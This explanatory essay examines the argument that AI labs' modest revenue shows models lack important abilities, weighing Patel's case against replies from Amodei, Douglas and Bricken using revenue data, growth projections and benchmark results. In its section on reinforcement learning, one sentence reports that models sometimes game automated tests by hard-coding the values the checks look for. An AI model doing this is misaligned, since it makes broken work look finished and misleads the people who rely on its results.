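# How Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken answer the revenue-gap argument

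## What the revenue-gap argument says

The revenue-gap argument is that AI models must lack something important because the companies selling them earn so little. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, while AI companies earn billions. If the models could do what knowledge workers do, employers would pay far more for them.

The argument's best-known advocate is Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with AI researchers and writes essays on the same subjects. Three people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argue against it. Dario Amodei co-founded the company and is its chief executive. Sholto Douglas works on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds. Trenton Bricken works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

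On 22 May 2025, in Patel's podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas and Bricken said that existing training methods would automate office work, given enough data from the jobs concerned. Patel (2025) disputed this on 2 June in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which quoted Bricken by name but gave no revenue figures. Douglas and Bricken were not replying to the revenue figures, because Patel (2025) only published them on 2 December, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which compared the labs' revenue with the world's wages. Douglas did mention salaries in May, but only to say that the wages at stake would easily repay the cost of gathering the data. Amodei replied to the revenue argument in February 2026, in Patel's episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

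### The premises

The argument takes up only a few sentences of Patel's December essay. Written out in steps, it is:

1. If AI models could do the work of knowledge workers, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them.
2. Firms spend billions.
3. So the models cannot do the work of knowledge workers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody in the dispute denies that firms were spending billions in late 2025. The claim about how firms would behave does need defending, and Patel defends it by comparing AI adoption with hiring. Companies hire all the time, even though they can rarely tell a good candidate from a bad one in advance and a bad hire is expensive. An AI worker would avoid most of these problems. It could read a firm's files and messages in minutes, and a firm that had found one good copy could start as many more as it wanted. Patel concludes that a model as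 able as a person would spread through firms faster than people do. He therefore dismisses slow adoption as an excuse, but Amodei disagrees.

Patel's essay uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Revenue in the billions is good evidence that nobody sells such a system, but much weaker evidence of how far the models fall short, because revenue need not rise in step with ability. By Patel's own account, an office job consists of a great many small tasks that require judgement and local knowledge and change from day to day. If a model handles most of them, the employer still needs a person for the rest and keeps paying that person's salary. Revenue could therefore stay low while the models came quite close to AGI, then climb steeply once they could take over whole jobs.

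Patel adds that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with the median worker overestimates what it can earn. A model that matched the best workers, he says, might have an explosive effect. His point supports the premise about spending if AI performs at the top of the human range, but weakens it if AI performs in the middle.

### Why revenue and not benchmarks

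Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, had been rising quickly for years when Patel wrote. He looked at sales instead because tests of ability had misled him before. Patel writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers had since made great progress on general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he once took to be the last obstacles, but those jobs still existed.

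The February 2026 interview contains another case. Three years earlier, Amodei had told Patel that models would soon be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel granted that this had come true, but said he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work.

There is also a reason to distrust the scores themselves. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who puts part of the progress on benchmarks down to the billions of dollars that labs spend on experts. The experts write questions and model answers directed at the very abilities that the benchmarks test. Paying customers are harder to prepare for in this way, since each firm has files, habits and exceptions that no trainer has seen. Patel's summary is that models grow more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, and more useful at the rate that people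 with long timelines predict. (A timeline here is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.)

Critics often accuse sceptics of moving the goal posts whenever a model passes a test. Patel accepts that the charge is often fair but thinks some movement is justified, because if models pass the test and the labs still don't earn trillions of dollars, the test was too narrow. He expects to move the goal posts again. He forecasts that in 2030 the labs will earn hundreds of billions of dollars and will have made significant progress on continual learning, meaning lasting improvement on the job from experience, but that some further ability will still be missing. A standard in dollars is harder to move, because Patel could not easily call it too narrow if the labs came to earn trillions from office work.

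But revenue can overstate or understate what AI models can do. It can overstate their ability to replace workers because it includes money from other uses. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes students who use OpenAI's ChatGPT for help with homework and parents who plan trips with it. Revenue can understate ability if competing labs cut their prices, because the same work then brings in less money. This has already happened on a small scale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

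### The size of the gap

Press reports use two measures of revenue, which can differ by a factor of two for a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains that the usual method is to multiply the latest month by 12. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison quotes, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the results. Recognised revenue is what a company has booked in a period under accounting rules, and is the figure reported in securities filings.

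Anthropic said its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its recognised revenue for the whole year was nearly $4.6 billion, as Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports from Reuters' account of the draft share prospectus. The two figures are consistent. Anthropic booked $1.2 billion in the first half of the year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and $1.4 billion in the third quarter. That leaves about $2 billion for the fourth quarter, or $8 billion at an annual rate, and December's rate would be above the quarter's average because the company was growing.

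Patel puts the labs' revenue "4 orders of magnitude" below the wages of knowledge workers. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so four of them make 10,000. For the wages he says only "10s of trillions"; $30 trillion will serve as an illustration. One ten-thousandth of that is $3 billion, which is less than Anthropic alone was earning. Amodei gave Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026 as about $10 billion, and

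$30 trillion ÷ $10 billion = 3,000,

which is about three and a half orders of magnitude, since the base-10 logarithm of 3,000 is 3.48.

But Patel wrote about the labs in general, and OpenAI was larger than Anthropic. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. This is consistent with the "$20B+" that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave for the year. Including OpenAI shrinks the gap to about three orders of magnitude.

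| Revenue | Amount | $30 trillion divided by it | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recognised, 2025 | $4.6 billion | about 6,500 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, annualised, start of 2026 | $10 billion | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, annualised, around the end of 2025 | $31.4 billion | about 960 | 3.0 |

The sum in the last row is rough. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way, and the sum leaves out Google and every other developer.

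So Patel's figure is too large by about a factor of ten. A different wage estimate would not fix this, because with revenue of $31.4 billion, a gap of four orders of magnitude would require wages of $314 trillion, and Patel later put the wages of all human workers at more than $50 trillion. His figure is closest to correct for Anthropic's booked revenue alone.

The total wage bill is a higher benchmark than Patel's argument requires. His premise is that firms would spend trillions on capable AI, but he does not claim they would spend as much as they now pay in salaries. If the benchmark is $3 trillion a year, for example, the two companies' revenue was about a hundredth of it.

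None of this matters much to the argument as Patel states it, because a hundredfold gap still needs explaining. It matters more to how long the gap will last. At tenfold growth a year, the rate Amodei reports for Anthropic, a gap ten times larger takes one more year to close. Anthropic's recognised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and the gap for Anthropic alone had fallen from a factor of 3,000 to about 440.

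### Models and methods

The revenue gap is evidence that today's models lack important abilities, but not that today's training methods cannot supply them. Firms' spending in 2025 reflects what the products available that year could do for them. It cannot show what the same methods would produce with more data, more computing power or a wider range of practice tasks.

Friar gives OpenAI's annualised revenue as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anyone who had taken the $2 billion as the limit of what the technology could earn would have been wrong within two years. Friar ties the growth to computing power, which grew at about the same rate. The methods also changed over this period, so the growth doesn't show that those of 2023 were sufficient. Douglas told Patel in May 2025 that the biggest change of the preceding year was the success of reinforcement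 learning in language models.

The two sides disagree little about the models. Amodei told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He added that everyone in Washington would know if there were a "country of geniuses in a data center," his name for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across fields and runs in very many copies. Bricken supposed for the sake of argument that the models have no general intelligence at all, and still expected white-collar tasks to be automated within five years.

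The dispute is really about whether current methods are enough. Patel thinks more data would not change office work much unless models also learn on the job. He bases this on how people learn and on his own attempts to use the models, not on revenue. Douglas says the current algorithms are enough if the labs have enough of the right data. Amodei says existing methods "may just be enough" for the highest level of ability, the country of geniuses, but he does not know for sure. He is confident that they are enough for trillions of dollars of revenue. Patel still expects AGI within a decade or two, and thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years.

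### The possible replies

Someone who wants to resist the argument, or to accept it and limit what follows from it, can reply in three ways.

- They can deny that able AI would earn trillions at once. If firms need years to approve, install and learn to use even a very good product, low revenue is compatible with high ability. This is Amodei's point about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy after it has become available.
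- They can say that the gap is closing. This concedes that revenue was small in late 2025 and treats the figure as one point on a steep curve, as Amodei does when he cites Anthropic's growth.
- They can grant both the gap and the missing abilities, and say that known methods will supply what is missing. Douglas and Bricken had taken this position before Patel published his figures.

The three are compatible, and Amodei holds all of them. But the more of the 2025 gap slow adoption explains, the less is left for missing abilities to explain.

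## Douglas and Bricken: present methods and enough data would automate office work

Near the end of the May 2025 interview, Douglas told Patel to expect a drop-in white-collar worker, an AI system that can take over an office job much as a new hire would. He thought this was "very likely" within two years and "almost overdetermined in five". His forecast assumes that AI keeps improving.

Bricken argued that even if progress "totally stalls" and the labs have to teach the models every task by hand, AI should take over office tasks within five years, because the tasks are so valuable and data about them is so easy to collect. Douglas agreed, saying that the current algorithms are sufficient "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". He said the cost of that data is trivial compared with the salaries at stake, and added that he saw no sign of a stall.

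In this scenario, the invention of new algorithms stalls, but the labs would keep training models on the new data with the methods of 2025.

### How the training works

Douglas has in mind reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. The program may compare an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. Labs previously relied on people to compare pairs of answers, but people judge answers badly and are biased by things like length. Automatic checks are more accurate, although models sometimes cheat by finding the values a test looks for and writing them straight into the code.

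In reinforcement learning, a model that never completes a task earns no reward and so learns nothing from it. Pre-training gets around this by teaching a model to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet, which leaves it able to do many tasks at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes dependable. Douglas thinks this is why AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games such as chess and Go, did not lead to general AI. It was superb at games but could not do real-world tasks even occasionally, so it had no successes to build on.

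Models improved at coding before other office work because code is easy to check by running it and its tests, and because the internet holds a vast amount of it. Douglas also gave non-technical reasons. Coding is worth a lot of money, so labs that were short of staff put people on it first. Researchers also respect a model that beats them at competition mathematics more than one that builds a good spreadsheet. If he is right, other office work lagged in 2025 partly because few people had worked on it.

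Labs can still grade some work that has no single right answer. Douglas cited an OpenAI study in which doctors wrote criteria for marking answers to medical questions, and models applied them well enough to grade the answers. His rule of thumb was that a model can probably apply any criterion that a person off the street could. He called great writing, which requires taste, a harder problem.

Douglas would get from tasks to whole jobs by making the tasks longer. The outcome of a long task, such as whether a website stays up or a business makes money, can be easier to judge than its steps. But a model will almost never complete a long task by luck. Recordings of office work could solve this problem. Douglas said a lab that could pre-train on "every screen in America" could set very different tasks from one that has only today's internet. For example, a model trained on recordings of thousands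 of people closing a company's accounts might sometimes do this correctly from the start. A simple check of whether the books balance would then be enough to train it further.

### What the data would cost

Neither Douglas nor Bricken put figures on the economics. Those below are invented, except for the price of running the model.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, per year | 100,000 workers at $60,000 | $6 billion |
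| Recordings, once | 5,000 workers paid $10,000 each to record their work | $50 million |
| Practice tasks, once | 2,000 tasks with automatic checks at $20,000 each | $40 million |
| Training, once | Computing power and staff | $200 million |
| Running the model, per year | 100,000 AI workers at $15,000 | $1.5 billion |

The running cost comes from the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. (A token is a word or part of a word.) An AI worker that reads 5 million tokens a day and writes half a million costs

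5 × $8 + 0.5 × $40 = $60 a day,

or $15,000 for 250 working days.

Employers would save $4.5 billion a year, so they would recover the one-off cost of $290 million in 24 days. If data and training cost ten times as much, they would still recover the cost within eight months. Douglas's claim that collecting the data is worthwhile therefore holds even with large errors in these figures. It is more sensitive to the running cost, because a model that needed four times as many tokens would cost as much as the person it replaced. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

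On this view, AI lacked the abilities Patel found missing in 2025 because nobody had collected the data for them, not because the algorithms were inadequate. Revenue would arrive one occupation at a time, and each would bring in little until models were trained well enough for it. Coding fits this pattern, and Patel exempts it from his claim that firms get little value from AI.

The calculation also assumes that 100,000 people do jobs similar enough for a single training effort to cover them all. Patel disagrees with this assumption.

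### Patel's reply

Patel wrote in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because more data would not enable the models to learn on the job. The two sides disagree somewhat less than this suggests, because Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment. Patel accepts that AI will take over many tasks, but he denies that a model that can do the tasks can do the job.

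He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. In February 2026 he told Amodei that they were perhaps seven out of ten at picking clips, and he was still hiring people to do it. His human editors improve because they notice what he and the audience like. A model also picks up his taste during a session, after he rewrites a few of its paragraphs, but loses it when the session ends.

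Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher dismisses each pupil at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never played. No pupil will learn to play from the notes, however good they become. Patel thinks someone who keeps rewriting a model's instructions is in the same position as the teacher.

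In his December essay, Patel doubts that training AI for tasks specific to one workplace is worth the cost. A biologist had told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel accepts that it is possible, but he points out that another lab prepares its slides differently and that office jobs are full of such local tasks.

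At the invented prices above, if five people at the lab earn $100,000 each and spend 2% of their time on these dots, the task costs $10,000 a year in wages. A single $20,000 practice task would then take two years to pay for itself, even if the model ran for free. Training for a whole occupation is cheap per worker because the cost is spread over 100,000 salaries instead of five. So the economics depend heavily on how much office work is specific to one workplace, which neither Patel nor his guests estimate.

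### Can models learn without a training run?

Patel had raised the problem of learning on the job during the May interview, and his guests gave rather different answers. Bricken suspected that users don't give the models enough context, or the tools to find it. He pointed out that people need teaching too, and that someone who has never used Photoshop will look for a demonstration. He also expected larger models to learn from fewer examples. He estimated that the human brain has 30 to 300 trillion synapses, while a large model of the time had about 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

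Douglas conceded more, saying there was no evidence that models could learn as quickly as people. He suspected that a model would become "incredible" at Patel's work if it had a feedback loop for the podcast, but no product let users build one. Models could only keep written notes. He considered it an open question whether notes would be enough or whether feedback would have to change the model itself. Collecting the feedback is also tricky. When Claude's code was 90% right, Douglas sometimes closed the suggestion and copied what he wanted from it, and a system that recorded this as a failure would wrongly learn that the code was bad.

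This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that current algorithms suffice. If a model has to learn each user's preferences by changing its weights, someone must first find a reliable way to do that from a few messy corrections. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks people and models differ only in degree here. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Greenblatt says that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Greenblatt adds that models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but are improving in both respects. Even so, Greenblatt shares Patel's doubt that AI would automate office work on a massive scale without further progress.

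Mowshowitz himself thinks Patel gives up too early. Employers may wait years for a new employee to become profitable, and an American doctor needs a degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Few firms have invested anything comparable in an AI for a single role. He also suggests simpler fixes, such as starting every session with a set of Patel's past edits. That might well restore the taste a model loses between sessions, if examples can convey it.

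By December Patel was also objecting that the labs were paying for practice tasks that teach models to use browsers and Excel, which would be a waste of money if the models were about to learn such things on the job. Amodei answered in February 2026 that the tasks are meant to make the models generalise, not to cover every skill. He had seen this happen in pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of texts and did poorly on others, but GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web, could continue a list of house sizes and prices without having seen that exact task. If training on office tasks generalises in the same way, the biologist's lab won't need a training run of its own.

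Amodei relies on in-context learning, a model's adaptation to the material in its current session, for knowledge particular to a firm. He described it as a slightly weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. A session could hold a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He considers two existing methods, in-context learning and broad training, enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. His main evidence was coding, where users rarely complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel objected that programmers are unusual because the code itself stores much of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei took this as support for his view, since the model had read in one session what might take a new engineer six months to absorb.

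They are both right about coding, but coding is weak evidence for jobs where the relevant knowledge isn't written down. Amodei answered that an AI video editor could study Patel's old interviews and past edits, read what viewers write, and question him and his staff. He guessed this was one to three years away. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two, possibly just by making sessions longer. Patel replied that session lengths had barely grown in about two years and that users found models worse in very long sessions. Amodei called that an engineering problem.

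Models have since become much faster at learning within a session. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts them in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently they work out what to do. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model it released in September 2026, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Douglas had no such evidence in 2025. But the benchmark doesn't test whether models remember what they learned months earlier, as Patel's editors do.

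### The forecasts

Douglas told Patel that, by some point between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer, or a couple of hours of competent independent work. This turned out to be right. In February 2026 Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. In September Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer after running more than 20 billion tokens through it on practical tasks. At least at first, the effect on output was smaller than this might suggest. Amodei estimated in February that coding models sped up work by 15–20% overall.

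Douglas and Bricken's forecasts about computer use were more cautious than Patel made them sound. Patel wrote that they expected an AI to be able to do his taxes by the end of 2026, from finding the receipts in his email to submitting the form. In the interview, Douglas said "absolutely" only about expense reports. He said an AI would reliably do the whole tax return "if someone cares about it", meaning if a lab trained a model to interpret the tax code. Patel asked whether models would still be unable to do things that nobody had trained them for. This was a fair question, because a lab could easily justify the training for taxes, which millions of people file, but not for the biologist's slides.

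Patel gave even odds for 2028 on a harder task, in which the AI would have to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, and chase people for missing invoices. He expected slow progress because a model might work for two hours before anyone could check the result, and because the internet contains few recordings of people using computers. Mowshowitz replied that a tax return breaks into small steps that are easy to check. He also doubted that the human standard was very high, since his own accountants had once forgotten his city tax.

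Scores on computer-use tests have risen quickly. Amodei said models had gone from about 15% to 65–70% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, in a year and a quarter, but that unreliability still held back deployment. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The model can fill in online forms and update customer records, so Douglas's forecast about expense reports looks sound, but its score is still too low for most people to let it file a tax return unchecked.

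### Tests on paid work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the files and their own finished work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of the 230 reserved for scoring. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 95 of the 230.

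Within about a year, AI systems thus gained many of the abilities they lacked in 2025. We can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from new data and how much from new algorithms. The scores are also little evidence about learning on the job, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with people and made sure that each brief contained all the necessary information, which employees rarely get. Patel could therefore accept the result without changing his mind.

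Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to his objection by giving models its own staff's work. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work. For one task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, which counts against the idea that enough context can replace experience. However, Epoch had dropped a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is slight evidence that general progress can automate a local task without a training run for it.

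The next round included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 reached 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that does this would struggle to learn from its mistakes on the job. This is the weakness in self-assessment that Greenblatt described.

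Bricken's claim about stalled progress and Patel's figure of 25% remain untested because progress did not stall. To test them, a lab would have to keep its May 2025 algorithms and add only data, and no lab competing to build the best model has a reason to do that. Douglas's forecast of a drop-in worker does not depend on progress stalling. He thought such a worker was very likely by a date six months after Epoch published its November results.

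## Amodei's first answer: revenue has grown about tenfold a year

Amodei's first reply to the revenue figures is that they are rising too fast for any one figure to mean much. He told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company added "another few billion" in January 2026. He did not expect this growth rate to last, because the economy is only so large, and he guessed that it would slow somewhat during 2026.

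He expected fast growth even before that interview. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), he said the "most likely world" might be one in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then less than half of OpenAI's.

### The same growth in booked revenue

Amodei's figures are run rates, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. The investment firm InterCapital gives nearly the same series for Anthropic's run rate: $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. A run rate can make a growing company look better than it is, so Anthropic's booked revenue is a useful check on the claim.

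| Period | Recognised revenue | Same period a year earlier | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $0.38 billion | 12-fold |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $1.2 billion | 13.5-fold |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 12-fold |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | about $2.6 billion | 13-fold |

Dina gives the 2025 figures and reports twelvefold growth, which puts 2024 revenue at about $380 million. Nolan gives the figures for the first half of 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives the nine-month total. Booked revenue is much smaller than the run rate at any given date, but it has grown at least as fast, so Amodei's "10x" was, if anything, slightly low.

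Revenue is also spread across more customers than before. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Dina, while the top five supplied a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, roughly in step with revenue. Some of the money may not last. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies, though that share is small compared with a twelvefold increase.

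### How long the gap would last

If revenue multiplies by *g* each year, the time it takes to grow from one level to another is

years = log(target ÷ starting revenue) ÷ log(*g*).

Revenue has to grow a hundredfold to get from $10 billion to $1 trillion, which takes 2 years at tenfold growth a year, 2.9 years at fivefold and 4.2 years at threefold. So a gap that looks enormous in any one year can close within a few years, even if growth slows a lot. The last column of the table below starts instead from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

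| Growth per year | $1 trillion, starting from $10 billion in January 2026 | $1 trillion, starting from $81 billion in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | end of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| Fivefold | late 2028 | spring 2028 |
| Threefold | early 2030 | early 2029 |
| Twofold | 2032 | mid-2030 |

Amodei's forecast allows for slower growth. He told Patel that he found it hard to see how revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. Going from $200 billion to $2 trillion in two years means growing a little over threefold a year. He thought the country of geniuses might make revenue grow three- to tenfold a year even at that size, though he admitted that no company that large had ever grown so fast.

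The forecast extends past growth only as far as hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. The last tenfold increase, into the trillions, depends on an AI system that does not exist yet. Someone who doubts that system will arrive by 2028 can accept every figure in Anthropic's accounts and still reject the forecast of trillions.

Anthropic's growth may also overstate the industry's, because Anthropic can grow by taking customers from its competitors, which adds nothing to the industry's total revenue. The combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew between four- and fivefold, from about $7 billion in 2024 to about $31 billion at the end of 2025. This weakens the "10x" claim but not the conclusion Amodei draws from it, because at 4.4-fold growth a year from the start of 2026, the two companies' combined revenue would pass $1 trillion in the first half of 2028 and $3 trillion in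 early 2029.

### What happened in 2026

The curve did bend during 2026, at first upwards. InterCapital reports a run rate of $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion by late May. It also quotes Amodei telling CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter. The run rate rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion during that quarter, so he must have meant an annual rate. Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

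Later figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and from the amended share prospectus, as described in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Ehsan calculated the September figure from the prospectus. The last column shows what the figure would have been if it had grown tenfold a year from $10 billion on 1 January.

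| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Tenfold curve |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | $30 billion | $18 billion |
| Late May | $47 billion | $25 billion |
| End of July | over $65 billion | $38 billion |
| End of September | about $71 billion | $56 billion |
| End of October | about $81 billion | $68 billion |

Booked revenue was also above the curve. It ran at an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $42 billion on the curve for mid-August, the middle of the quarter.

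But the lead was shrinking. Nolan reports that third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, whereas second-quarter revenue was 144% higher than first-quarter revenue. Over a year, growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.6, and 144% a quarter would multiply it by 35. Growth in the run rate slowed even more sharply in late summer. The run rate rose by at most 9% in August and September together, a pace at which it would take more than a year to double. It then rose 14% in October, which would be nearly fivefold growth if sustained for a year. To finish the year at $100 billion, on the tenfold curve, it would need to grow 11% in each of November and December.

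Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slow quarter mainly to the models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Before the October figure came out, he guessed that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter. October was a good month, which fits his guess, but one month isn't enough to confirm it. Anthropic also warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

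An illustrative $30 trillion in knowledge workers' wages is 370 times the $81 billion in revenue of Anthropic alone. The ratio was 3,000 at the start of the year, so it fell about eightfold in ten months. The $50 trillion that Patel gives for all human wages is about 620 times Anthropic's revenue.

### Does growth answer Patel?

Amodei's answer addresses only part of Patel's argument. If revenue rose because the models got better, Patel was right that the models of 2025 lacked abilities, and the growth shows that those abilities were arriving quickly. Mowshowitz's account of the third quarter even supports Patel's premise. If customers hold back or go elsewhere within months when a model disappoints them, they are quick to pay for ability, and low revenue is good evidence that the models lack it.

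This growth is a reason not to forecast a long wait from the size of the gap. But Patel did expect revenue to grow, and his forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 now looks cautious. OpenAI's run rate passed $25 billion earlier in 2026. Unless it has since fallen, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in more than $100 billion a year, which puts them at the bottom of his range about four years early.

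Patel's forecast could still prove right, because he also predicts that revenue will not reach the trillions. If the two companies' combined revenue starts at $106 billion, which is probably too low, it would have to grow less than about 1.8-fold a year on average to still be under $1 trillion in mid-2030. For Amodei to be right, with $2 trillion by the end of 2029, it would have to grow at least 2.5-fold a year on average. Both rates are well below any combined growth the two companies have reported so far. Another year of fourfold growth would make Patel's forecast hard to defend, but if revenue only doubled, the question would remain open.

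The kind of work customers pay for matters as much as total revenue. When Amodei told Patel what large firms were buying, his main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If the world had 30 million programmers who each cost their employers $50,000 a year, their wages would total $1.5 trillion, and AI companies that collected a third of that would earn $500 billion. On these invented figures, programming alone could raise revenue to the middle of Patel's range without any model learning to do the jobs he has in mind, though it could not plausibly raise it to several trillion dollars.

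If revenue from work that has no codebase for a newcomer to read, such as video editing or managing a small firm's accounts, grew as fast as coding revenue did, that would be better evidence against Patel than another year of tenfold growth in coding. It would suggest that models can do without human-like learning on the job, or that they have acquired it. If revenue growth levelled off as the market for coding tools filled up, Patel's explanation would look more plausible than Amodei's.

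### Why not buy more computing power?

Patel also doubted that Amodei was acting on his own forecast. Amodei had recently said in a DealBook interview that Anthropic bought computing power, or compute, more responsibly than its competitors. Yet Anthropic was predicting AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Patel thought a worker like that would be worth trillions, so a company that believed in the forecast should want the largest data center it could get.

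Amodei replied that data centers take a year or two to build and reserve, so in early 2026 he had to decide how much compute Anthropic would need in 2027. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He could therefore order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, for a total of $5 trillion. But if revenue reached even $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that would save the company. He also considered much larger shortfalls. At fivefold growth, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly compute bill. If revenue reached $1 trillion a year late, Anthropic would have $100 billion to pay that bill.

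Patel objected that geniuses don't have to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna would not hire them, they could start their own companies, or do AI research for Anthropic. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion would. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first, since the geniuses might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

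Amodei had presented his caution as doubt about how fast customers would adopt the technology, which doesn't answer Patel's suggestion that the AI could go into business for itself. His last point, that the AI might arrive late, does answer it, because there would then be no geniuses to put to work when the bills came due. That possibility also fits the odds Amodei gave elsewhere in the interview, about 50/50 for arrival within one to three years and 90% within ten. At those odds, no company should stake its survival on arrival within three years, even for a very large prize.

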